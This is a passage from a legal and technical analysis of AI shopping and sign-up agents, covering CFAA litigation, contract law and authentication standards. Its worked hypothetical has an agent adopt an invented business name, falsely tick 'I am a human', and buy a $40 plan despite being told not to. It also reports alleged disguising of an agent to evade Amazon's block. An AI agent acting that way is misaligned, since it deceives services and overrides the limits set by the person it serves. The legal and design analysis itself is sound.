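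The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity mainly because of how Amazon's theory would affect other developers. EFF advises programmers who build tools for using websites in new ways, and it says they often ask about their risk under the CFAA. On its page for a brief that the American Civil Liberties Union joined, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Knight Institute warns that Amazon's reading would also discourage public-interest journalism and research.

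EFF is right about which computers communicate, and the panel quoted its description. But most of Amazon's worries don't depend on that, because an agent that buys the wrong item or falls for a fraudulent page does the same damage from a customer's laptop as from a data centre. The better argument for Perplexity is that a hacking statute is too harsh a remedy, since under Amazon's theory a website could make using a shopping tool a potential federal crime by sending the tool's maker a letter.

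The alleged evasion is harder to defend. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that the evasion makes no difference under the CFAA, because Amazon aimed its block at the customer's software and the customer's password still worked. That argument is persuasive on the customer's right to enter, but it does not give Perplexity a right to conceal what its software is. A court could consider the concealment under other laws.

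### What has happened since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the decision had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then returned to the trial court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), it filed an amended complaint on 21 September alleging that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with its own servers' behavior. The August ruling depends on a description of how those servers work, and it would lose its main factual support if Amazon showed that they contact its store directly.

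Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store login details. Meta says that Muse uses secure storage for what users share and cannot see their passwords.

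Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also has interests on both sides of the question. As Wu points out, its own "Buy for Me" feature sends an agent to other retailers' websites to buy things for Amazon's customers.

### Agents that run on a provider's servers

The August ruling is least reliable as a guide to agents that run in the cloud. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI. Cooley warns developers that such agents carry more legal risk because the provider's computers communicate with the website directly.

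It would be odd if liability depended on where the agent runs. Two customers could give the same instruction to the same model, and only the provider that rented a server instead of using the customer's laptop would be liable. Wu proposes asking whose purposes the agent was serving. A provider whose agent follows the customer's instructions would share the customer's right to enter, wherever the software runs, but would lose that right if it used the visit for its own purposes. For example, the provider's agent could log in to buy boots the customer asked for, but the provider could not use the same login to copy prices for a rival shop.

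This test reflects the reason for the visit better than a test based on cables and servers, but it is harder to apply because the website never receives the customer's instruction. Wu answers that a website can examine the requests it receives and get the rest from the provider during a lawsuit. That is a slow and expensive way to determine whether a visit is allowed, and no court has adopted the test.

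The August panel dealt with people who already had Amazon accounts. When an agent opens its own account, there may be no existing customer whose right the provider could share. The agent's operator starts with only the public's right to visit the sign-up page. The legality of any further access depends on whether the service authorised the new account holder by issuing a password.

There is a good argument that an AI agent is authorized to use a service that gives an account to anyone who completes a form. On that view, a rule that only humans may register is a term of service, and breaking it is not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The service can reply that it offered the account to a human and that the agent got it by deception. That reply is stronger if the agent had to defeat a CAPTCHA, which is a technical barrier as well as a rule. A court could go either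 way, because *Van Buren* left open which kinds of restrictions make access unauthorized.

In the LinkedIn case, hiQ won the best-known ruling on access to public pages, but it had also paid contractors who used fake accounts to view pages behind LinkedIn's login. In December 2022 it settled, accepting a $500,000 judgment for breach of contract and agreeing that its use of fake accounts could support liability under the CFAA. The settlement is not a precedent, but it is a warning about using accounts with invented identities.

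### What services can still use

*Breach of contract* is the most direct route if the terms bind the operator. The service has to prove only that the operator agreed to a rule and broke it, not that any hacking took place. The difficulty is proving a loss. Suppose Amazon earns 50 cents from advertisements on an ordinary shopping trip and nothing when an agent does the shopping. A customer who sends an agent 100 times costs Amazon $50, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Closing the account is cheaper, though Wu notes that nothing in the case record shows Amazon closing the account of anyone who used the Assistant.

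Suing the AI agent's provider would be worth more, but the provider may never have accepted the service's terms. The alleged "Buy with Pro" accounts are different because whoever manages an account has probably agreed to its terms. A service can also claim that a provider induced customers to break their contracts with it.

There is some precedent for suing the toolmaker. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. In McCarthy, Goldman recalls that RMG seemed to give the software to brokers, who ran it themselves, while RMG passed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. He wonders whether the Perplexity ruling means that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or that Amazon should win on another theory. The second seems more likely, since the panel expressly left other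 theories open.

*Trespass to chattels* is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and courts have applied it to servers. In California, the owner has to show that the intruder damaged the system or impaired how it works. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel addresses on six occasions. Intel lost in the California Supreme Court because the emails had not harmed its computers, though they had annoyed managers and taken up staff time. A federal court had earlier stopped Bidder's Edge, a price-comparison company, from sending eBay's servers roughly 100,000 requests a day. The claim therefore suits a service whose servers are burdened by many agents much better than one that objects to a single agent making few requests.

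*California's computer access statute* can still apply where the facts differ from Perplexity's. It has no $5,000 threshold, and Amazon argued that its permission requirements are simpler. But the Ninth Circuit limited the statute in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), where a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's files for customers entitled to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The court held that using a forbidden method did not violate the statute when taking the files was generally permitted. An agent that looks up its own user's orders has a similar defence, which would not cover an agent that registers under a false name to reach something its operator was not entitled to see.

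*The BOTS Act*, a federal law of 2016, is a narrower rule against automation. It forbids bypassing a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits for events such as concerts and sports matches. It also forbids reselling tickets that the reseller knows, or should know, someone obtained this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the law, and ticket companies cannot sue under it.

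The law prohibits getting around ticket limits and other controls, whether a person or a bot does it. An agent can therefore legally buy two tickets if that is within the limit and it bypasses no controls. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, over its use of thousands of Ticketmaster accounts, many of them fictitious. The FTC alleged that the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. The average was below six per account, so each account could look like an ordinary fan's.

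Services have also sued the operators of fake-account networks. In December 2023 Microsoft obtained a court order to seize websites belonging to a group it called Storm-1152, which had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and also sold tools for getting past CAPTCHAs. Cases like this are easier than Amazon's because the accounts exist to deceive the service and the buyers often use them for fraud. They are a poor guide to cases where a single agent opens one odd account to do a legitimate task.

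### China's consent rule

Chinese courts have taken a different approach when one company wants data that users have given to another. In *Weibo v. Maimai* (2016), the Beijing Intellectual Property Court considered a networking app that took user data from Weibo, a large social network, through an interface Weibo had opened to developers. The court held that the user must authorise the platform to share the data, the platform must authorise the outside company to take it, and the user must then authorise that company as well. Lawyers call this the triple authorisation principle.

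The American equivalent is *Power Ventures*, but the two cases rest on different kinds of law. The Beijing court applied unfair competition law, so it could protect the platform's investment without finding that anyone had hacked it. A revised version of that law, in effect since October 2025, forbids a business to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. That wording would be useful to a company in Amazon's position, since Amazon's main complaint is that a competitor disguised its software to get past a block.

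*Weibo v. Maimai* concerned data passing between two companies, so it does not settle whether an agent that taps through an app on the user's own phone needs permission from the app's operator. That dispute has also arisen in China, where ByteDance released a phone assistant in December 2025 that could operate other companies' apps. Some users found that WeChat, China's largest messaging app, logged them out, and ByteDance soon restricted what the assistant could do.

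### Did the designer's agent break in?

The agent probably did not break the law by entering the services, at least when it first signed up. If it ran on the designer's laptop, the August ruling suggests that the designer accessed the services and the agent was a tool. If it ran on the provider's servers, a court might treat the provider as the one who entered. In either case, the services let in anyone who completed the form, and none had told the designer to stay away. GitHub's rule that only a human may create an account is just a term of service. The invented studio name resembles the pseudonyms that the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for using.

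The services would also have trouble proving the $5,000 loss that a civil claim under the CFAA requires. If two employees at the social media company each spent five hours investigating the account, at $100 an hour, the loss would be only $1,000. A claim for trespass to chattels is no stronger, because two new accounts and a few posts do not slow anyone's servers. The services can still close the accounts and bring contract claims, but those claims are worth very little.

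The legal risk rises if the agent returns after being banned. Suppose the social media company suspends the account and sends its holder a notice forbidding any return, and the agent registers again under another invented name. The facts now look more like *Power Ventures*, because the company has told this particular user to leave, in addition to setting general terms. But the notice goes to the studio's email address, where the agent reads it and the designer may not. The CFAA punishes only intentional access, and a designer who never saw the notice probably did not intend to defy it.

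## Whether a person is bound by terms that their agent accepted

The designer probably has a contract with each of the three services, despite never having seen their terms. American law has allowed software to make contracts for about 25 years. The law is less settled when an agent accepts something its operator told it to refuse. If a court treats the agent as the operator's tool, the operator is usually bound. If the court instead applies the rules for human agents, the operator has a better chance of avoiding the contract.

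### What a click does

When a person clicks "I agree", an American court asks whether the website showed the terms, or a link to them, where a reasonable visitor would notice, and whether the visitor clearly signalled agreement. If so, the terms can bind a visitor who hasn't read them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms whose link was in tiny grey type that visitors could easily miss.

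An AI agent that reads a page's code detects grey type as easily as a large green button, so a service could argue that print too faint for a person still gave the agent enough notice of the terms. A court might well reject that argument, since the notice rule protects the person who will owe the money. Agreement is a bigger problem than notice, because software does not intend to agree to anything.

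### The American statutes

Legislators addressed the lack of human intention long before language models existed. Every US state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. AI agents easily fit its definition of an "electronic agent", which is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to an action without a person reviewing it.

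Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The designer's sign-ups involve two electronic agents, because a registration page is also an electronic agent. A person and an electronic agent can form a contract too, for example when the person freely does something they have reason to know will make the agent complete the deal. In both cases, ordinary contract law determines the terms.

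UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer this from the circumstances. Section 9 also requires the click to be the act of the person the service wants to bind. According to the National Conference's official comments, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, and the intention to contract comes from "the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out a weakness in this reasoning, which is that the company that programs an AI agent and the customer who uses it may want different things. For example, a provider might build its agent to favour a shop that pays the provider.

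Under the federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004), a contract does not lose its force solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves the test for attribution to other law. A state that adopts UETA can apply UETA instead of E-SIGN, so E-SIGN matters most in New York, whose own signature law does not mention electronic agents.

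Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some mistakes. An individual dealing with someone else's electronic agent can escape the effect of their own error if all of these conditions hold:

1. The electronic agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
2. On learning of it, they promptly tell the other side about the error and that they did not intend to be bound.
3. They take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the other side asks.
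4. They have not used it or benefited from it.

A shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 and never sees a confirmation page could use this rule, and the seller cannot use its terms to exclude the rule.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule also covers mistakes by the shopper's own agent. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, suggest that it does, so a customer whose agent bought 100 mugs instead of one could reverse the purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* gives a similar reading. This reading would be good for consumers, but the wording weighs against it. The section refers to an error "made by the individual", and the official comment treats a machine's error as a system error, which this rule does not cover. So the designer could undo their own wrong click on a badly built page, but would have to rely on the general law of mistake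 if the agent made the same click.

### Tool or legal agent

UETA's comments describe an electronic agent as a tool. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares it to a typewriter or a fax machine. If the agent malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, its user bears the consequences, as with any other machine.

Software can't be an agent under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, because both the principal and the agent must be persons. A person in this sense is anything that can hold rights and owe duties, which includes companies but not programs. Software also can't consent to an agency relationship.

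Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, but suggests that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that giving capable programs the status of legal agents would protect their users and the people who deal with them. A court could also apply particular agency rules by analogy without deciding that a program is a person.

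The most useful of these rules concern authority. An agent has *actual authority* to do whatever they reasonably believe the principal wants, even if the principal never mentioned it, as with the expensive courier in Desai and Riedl's example.

*Apparent authority* protects an outsider who reasonably believes that an agent has permission, but only if the belief comes from something the principal did. DeMott gives the example of a man who arranged to buy scrap railcars using an email address at a company called Recovery Express. He took the railcars, his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The seller lost, because giving someone an email address does not suggest that they can buy railcars on the company's behalf.

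*Ratification* happens when a principal learns what an agent did without permission and accepts it anyway. The principal must know the important facts and cannot accept only part of the deal.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), discussing Australian law, explains that under agency law a principal can try to escape a contract by denying that any agency existed or by arguing that the agent exceeded its authority. Neither argument works if the AI agent is treated as the operator's tool. This tool theory is harsher on operators, but it is probably the better starting point, because a service cannot see what an operator typed to an agent and the operator chose to let the agent act unchecked. The theory is least fair to a consumer who gave clear instructions to a badly made product, but that consumer's real complaint is against the provider.

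### Treating the provider as the user's agent

Some lawyers would address that complaint by treating the provider as the legal agent, since a company is a legal person. Stern and Greenwood argue that a provider that operates an agent for a customer may be acting as the customer's agent, depending on how the customer set up the software and what the provider's terms say. The provider would then owe a *fiduciary duty*, an obligation to put the customer's interests first. It could not secretly steer purchases to a partner, and it could be liable for ignoring instructions. Some providers' terms already describe such a relationship.

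Treating the provider as the customer's agent would give the customer someone to sue who has money, but this will often be hard to establish, because the provider must have agreed to act under the customer's control. In a case that DeMott discusses, a sponsor paid $8,000 towards a website and hoped to benefit from it, but the website's operator was not the sponsor's agent because the sponsor had no right to control what the site published. A provider that sells the same software to a million customers and can change it at any time looks more like a supplier than an agent. Providers also have reason to resist being treated as agents, since Perplexity won its August appeal by describing its Assistant as the customer's tool.

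### The UN's model law and the Singapore case

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed it. Under article 7, a system's action is attributed by the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that a court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These factors mostly point to the designer.

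Article 8, which countries may leave out, covers the machine errors that section 10's undo rule does not. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the other party cannot rely on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

Singapore's highest court decided a dispute of this kind in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used software to trade cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. When a fault at Quoine cut off the market data, B2C2's program used a fallback price its programmer had set: 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market price. Quoine's system was automatically closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, and it bought ether at that price on their behalf. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

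Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority considered what the programmer knew and intended from when he wrote the program until the trades. It found that he had not set the price to exploit a mistake, so the contracts stood. Judge Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, which is closer to the "should have known" test in article 8.

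The majority's approach suits a program that always does the same thing with the same input. It is less useful for a language model, because nobody wrote down in advance which plan the agent should choose, and the designer did not program it at all. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule about whose state of mind counts in automated deals, but left the question to judges.

German law starts from a similar principle. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over an airline booking that the person using a computer system, not the system itself, makes the declaration, and that the declaration's meaning depends on how a human would understand it.

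### The designer never saw the terms

The designer would argue that nobody can agree to terms they don't know exist. A service would reply that people accept unread terms every day, and that section 14 does not require any individual to have known about the terms. The service could add that an agent told to find clients online would predictably open accounts, so even under agency law the agent had implied authority to accept standard terms.

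The provider would probably side with the service. Melcher, Culp and Harned warn developers in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that if an agent cannot bind its user, the service may try to remove the agent and hold the developer liable for unauthorised access. The provider's terms are also likely to make the user responsible for what the agent does.

The service has the better argument, though there is little case law directly on point. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court held a company to the terms of a database that its software queried repeatedly, but that company admitted knowing the terms. The designer doesn't know the terms the agent accepted. Even so, the designer would do better to challenge a particular clause than the whole contract. Section 14 leaves ordinary contract law in place, so a court could enforce a ban on spam and still refuse to enforce a hidden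 charge of $500 for every automated post.

The invented studio name is no defence, because a person who makes a contract under a false name is still a party to it. If the designer later finds the accounts and keeps using them after reading the terms, the designer can no longer argue that they lacked notice.

### "I am a human" and "I am over 18"

If the designer is 34, the agent does no harm by ticking "I am over 18". According to DeMott, what matters in agency law is the principal's capacity rather than the agent's, and the tool theory leads to the same result.

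The case is harder if the operator is 16. In California, a minor can usually cancel a contract, but states differ on whether a minor who lied about their age loses that right or has to compensate the other side. The service would treat the ticked age box as the minor's lie, while the minor would say that they never told the agent to lie. The provider might point to its own minimum age. The service has a decent argument under the tool theory, but a court may hesitate to take away a minor's protection because of a box the minor never saw.

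The "I am a human" box is different because it exists to detect software. The service plainly wanted to know who was filling in the form, so it would be a poor reading for the designer to say that "I" means the account holder, who is human.

A contract is not automatically void because the agent falsely ticked a box saying it was human. Under American contract law, the service may cancel the contract if it reasonably relied on the false statement and the statement was either fraudulent or important. Only the service has that right, so the designer cannot use the agent's false statement to get out of the contract. If the service argues that no contract exists because a bot signed up, it cannot also sue for breach of contract. It would do better to argue that the designer made the contract through the agent and broke the rule that only humans may sign up.

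To win damages for fraud, the service would generally have to show that someone knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The designer, who never saw the box, would deny both. The provider would say that the agent was carrying out a customer's task. That defence is weaker here than elsewhere, because the provider can test whether its agent ticks such boxes and train it to stop and ask. Under the UN model law, using an automated system does not in itself excuse breaking a rule, and countries may still penalise false information about the use of one.

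### The paid plan

Suppose the designer had told the agent not to sign up for anything paid, but it bought a one-year code-hosting plan at $40 a month, using a card saved in the browser. The designer owes $480 if the contract is binding.

The designer would argue that the agent had no actual authority, because the instruction was explicit, and no apparent authority, because the designer never communicated with the service. This would be a good argument if the designer had sent a human assistant who openly named the designer as principal. But the agent hid the designer's existence, and under the Restatement, a hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that gave an agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected if the principal had been known. A service could reasonably believe that someone sent to open an account has authority to choose a $40 plan.

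The service would prefer the tool theory, under which the private instruction is irrelevant unless the designer can prove a mistake that contract law excuses. According to Stern and Greenwood, the mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that hurts the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

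The designer would struggle with the last two parts. People know that agents make bad purchases. Desai and Riedl cite a newspaper columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs in 2025, and the designer still chose to let the agent act without approval. The service had no reason to suspect a mistake unless the agent left a clue, such as typing "free plan only" in a comments box. Article 8 of the UN model law would probably not help the designer, for the same reason. A service could also try to settle the point in its terms, as some retailers do by treating every agent purchase as authorised.

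The provider would point to its disclaimers and say that the designer could have turned on approvals. The designer would answer that an agent that ignores a plain instruction is defective, whatever its settings. That is the designer's strongest claim, but a lawsuit would cost more than the $480 at stake, so the practical course is to cancel at once and ask for a refund. If the designer notices the first charge and keeps using the plan for months, the service can argue that the designer ratified the purchase.

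### Approvals, logs and spending limits

Melcher and colleagues recommend that agents pause and show the terms to their users before accepting them. This would have taken the designer only six minutes, two for each of three sign-ups. The designer could also have ticked the "I am a human" box truthfully and rejected the paid plan.

Proskauer worries that people who get used to an agent will approve its requests without reading them. That would do little to weaken the service's legal position, because clicking to approve counts even if the user didn't read the request. The approval would no longer protect the user from a bad deal, and it would make the deal harder to undo. Stern and Greenwood say that a customer who had a chance to correct an error and didn't has arguably adopted the transaction.

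If an agent doesn't pause, Melcher and colleagues say it should at least log the terms it accepted and show them to the user afterwards. A useful log would include the version of the terms, the wording beside each box and the agent's instructions at the time. The designer could use the log to prove the ban on paid plans, and the service could use it to prove that the designer received the terms on Tuesday and was still using the account on Friday.

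A spending limit works best when the payment company enforces it. Stripe's default cap of $100 a month would not have stopped a $40 plan, so the designer would have needed a limit of zero. A limit that appears only in the agent's instructions gives the designer little protection against the service.

A limit on what an agent may do has more legal force if the service has agreed to it. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that a consumer and a retailer could agree on a spending limit as a "security procedure" under UETA. If two sides have agreed on such a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, section 10 lets that side undo the result of an error the procedure would have caught. This rule covers machine errors as well as human ones, according to the official comment. So if the code host had agreed to check with the designer before any charge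 and then failed to do so, the designer could have cancelled the plan.

Ordinary sign-up forms give the parties no place to agree on such a limit. South and colleagues argue that a verifiable record of what an agent may do could serve as the agreed procedure and would reduce the need to argue about apparent authority.

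## How a service can check that an agent acts with its operator's authority

A service receiving an agent's request may want to know which software sent it, for which person, what that person allowed, and whether the person meant to allow this particular act. Engineers have workable ways to establish the first three, although many agents don't use them yet. The person's intent is much harder to check, because permission to post on a social network covers false posts as well as true ones.

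### Sharing a password or a session

The simplest way for a user to give an agent authority is to share a password with it. An agent can also work in a browser where the user has already logged in. The browser then holds a *session cookie*, a short piece of data that it sends with every request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Either way, the service can't tell from the login whether the user or an agent is acting.

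An agent that logs in with its operator's password can do everything the operator can do with that account. If a designer gives an agent the login to an old email account so that it can write to clients, the agent can also read bank statements and reset passwords on other sites. The designer can tell it not to, but the email service never receives that instruction. To withdraw access, the designer has to change the password, which locks out every other program that relied on it.

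South and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical case. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal gives it access to everything the physician could see, including a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard warning that the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

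Businesses often give an agent an API key, a secret string that a program sends with its commands. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents. Anyone who copies a key can use it. The key also doesn't identify the agent, and it typically stays valid for a long time.

### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing web requests, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google are writing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. It uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and makes signatures with it, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the process:

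1. The agent's provider publishes its public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs part of each request, including at least the domain name of the service and the address where the provider publishes its key. It also adds the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The service fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. The service checks the signature and the expiry time, then decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

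Signed requests give the service a more reliable identifier than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy, or a network address, which may belong to the cloud company that rents out the server. They would stop another company from passing off its bot as Perplexity's, for example. They would not have settled Amazon's complaint, because Perplexity could have chosen not to sign. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want services to recognise their software.

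The recommended maximum lifetime for a signature is 24 hours. Until it expires, someone who copies it may be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the service's domain name, that person can attach it to a different message to the same site. An agent can limit this reuse by also signing the page address and a *digest*, a short fingerprint of the message's contents. Both are optional, but a service that cares about what an agent posts should probably require them.

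A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's private key signed those parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the designer's provider used one key for all its customers, a service could not use the signature to tell the designer's agent from another customer's. Meunier and Major advise against giving each person a key, because services could use it to track them. That is reasonable, but a service then needs another way to identify the operator.

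### A token that names both the person and the agent

OAuth is the system behind the screen where you choose whether an app may read your calendar. If you agree, the app receives an *access token*, a temporary pass limited to what you approved, instead of your password.

Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, propose a version in which the token also names the agent. Suppose the designer already has an account with a code host and runs the agent through an app called ClientFinder. The process would be:

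1. The agent tells the app that it needs to publish a design sample for the designer. The app tries, and the code host refuses because the app has no valid token.
2. The app sends the designer's browser to the code host's login server, along with the agent's identifier.
3. The designer logs in and sees which app and which agent want access, and what they want to do.
4. The designer approves. The login server gives the app a short-lived, single-use code tied to the designer, the app and the agent.
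5. The app sends back the code with a separate token that proves the agent's identity. The login server checks that this is the agent the designer approved.
6. The login server issues the access token, and the app tries again.

The contents of the token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.codehost.example",
  "sub": "designer-27",
  "azp": "clientfinder-app",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-9" },
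  "aud": "https://api.codehost.example",
  "scope": "samples:publish",
  "iat": 1791190800,
  "exp": 1791194400
}
```

- `iss` is the issuer, the login server that created and signed the token. Nobody can change a line afterwards without spoiling the signature.
- `sub` is the subject, here the designer. It identifies an account, which may or may not lead to a legal name.
- `azp` is the app that asked for the token.
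- `act` is the actor, here the agent. Without this line, the code host's records would show only the designer and the app.
- `aud` is the audience, the service for which the token is meant. Other services should reject it.
- `scope` is what the designer allowed, which is to publish samples and nothing else.
- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. This token lasts from 9 to 10 a.m., Coordinated Universal Time, on 5 October 2026.

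The code host can now identify the software, the person and the permission. If the agent tries to buy a $40 plan, the code host can refuse because the scope doesn't include purchases.

The third step has a weakness. Senarath and Dissanayaka promise explicit consent, but their rules say only that the login server "MAY display a consent screen". A token issued without that screen would look exactly the same as one issued with it.

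South and colleagues propose a similar design with three tokens. One identifies the user, and another describes the agent, perhaps including its known limitations. The third, a delegation token, links the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when that permission expires. The user signs the delegation token, whereas in Senarath and Dissanayaka's design the login server signs the access token. The user's signature is better evidence that the user agreed. But few people manage their own signing keys, so an app or provider would probably hold the key for them, and the service would have to trust that company.

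### Signed permission to pay

Payments need more precise authorisation, because a token that allows "purchases" could cover a $12 plan or a $1,200 one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with signed records called *mandates*. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, describes two kinds. An Intent Mandate records the user's instruction, and a Cart Mandate records approval of a specific purchase. The user can approve the cart personally. If the user authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate only if the purchase meets the user's conditions exactly.

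Suppose the designer signs an Intent Mandate for code hosting at up to $15 a month. The agent could then buy a $12 plan by itself but would have to ask the designer before buying a $40 one. The code host could keep both mandates as evidence in case the designer later disputed the charge.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a shop check an agent when it arrives at the shop's website. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. Visa vets the agents and publishes their keys, and a label in each signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise an existing customer. A shop could use Visa's system alongside Google's, which shows what the customer approved.

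Spending limits can fail even when every signature is valid. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, points out that two simultaneous requests can read the same balance, so two $60 purchases could both pass on a $100 budget. ChainIT's system reserves the money before issuing a single-use approval tied to the exact payee, amount and other details. ChainIT has a product to sell, but the problem is real for any agent that can make several purchases at once.

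Mandates cover only payments. The designer's agent could send 400 emails and publish a false claim about a firm without spending anything, so neither act would require a mandate.

### Credentials that an agent can take to a new service

A *verifiable credential* is a signed digital statement about a person, an organisation or an agent. It works somewhat like a driving licence, which a bar can use to check a customer's age without phoning the licensing office. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, publishes the main format.

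The designer's agent might carry two credentials. A bank would sign the first to confirm that the designer is a customer whose identity it has checked. The designer would sign the second to permit the agent to open one code-hosting account before the end of October. The code host could check both signatures without having dealt with the designer before, but it would have to trust the bank. The designer might also use *selective disclosure*, which lets a person prove, for example, that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

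South and colleagues compare verifiable credentials with OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. A large identity provider such as Google handles those logins, so it could track which services a person's agents use. Verifiable credentials don't have to go through a single company. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways to renew tokens, cancel them and restrict them to one service, which credential systems would have to reproduce at scale. South and colleagues expect a mixture to be most practical, such as an ordinary login token with a credential inside it.

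A credential can also describe the agent itself, including its model and provider. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying these details does not guarantee how the agent will behave.

### How far along the standards are

The IETF has not yet finished any of these proposals for agents. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone replaces it. A working group can adopt a draft, but adoption means only that the group will work on it.

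Web Bot Auth is probably the closest to becoming a standard. Its working group missed its April 2026 target for finishing. In August the group's own draft replaced the earlier one by Meunier and Major, and the September version is still labelled as work in progress. Some companies are already using the protocol, including OpenAI, whose ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Meunier and Major still give examples of an older signature format because existing systems use it. They also say that most web requests carry no signature, but this is little evidence of how many agents sign, because people's ordinary browsing is unsigned too.

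Standards for delegation tokens are less settled. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired on 26 February 2026. Two months later, McGuinness wrote in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) that existing specifications still lacked a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across organisations.

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, think developers can mostly combine existing standards instead of inventing new ones. By September 2026 an IETF working group on software identity had adopted their draft. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) applies the idea to companies that host many agents for each customer. The hosting platform signs a grant for each agent, and a service decides once whether to trust the platform's signatures. Carleton works at Anthropic, which would be one such platform.

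The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that a NIST draft by Booth and colleagues gave no guidance on implementation. They assessed ten standards and guidance documents and judged only one ready for production use. That one, a pair of related systems called WIMSE and SPIFFE, identifies running software but doesn't determine what the software may do.

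Business practice lags behind the engineering. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. These figures cover organisations that manage their own agents. A freelancer who installs an agent is unlikely to do better unless the provider sets up a separate identity for it.

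### A valid token used on an attacker's instructions

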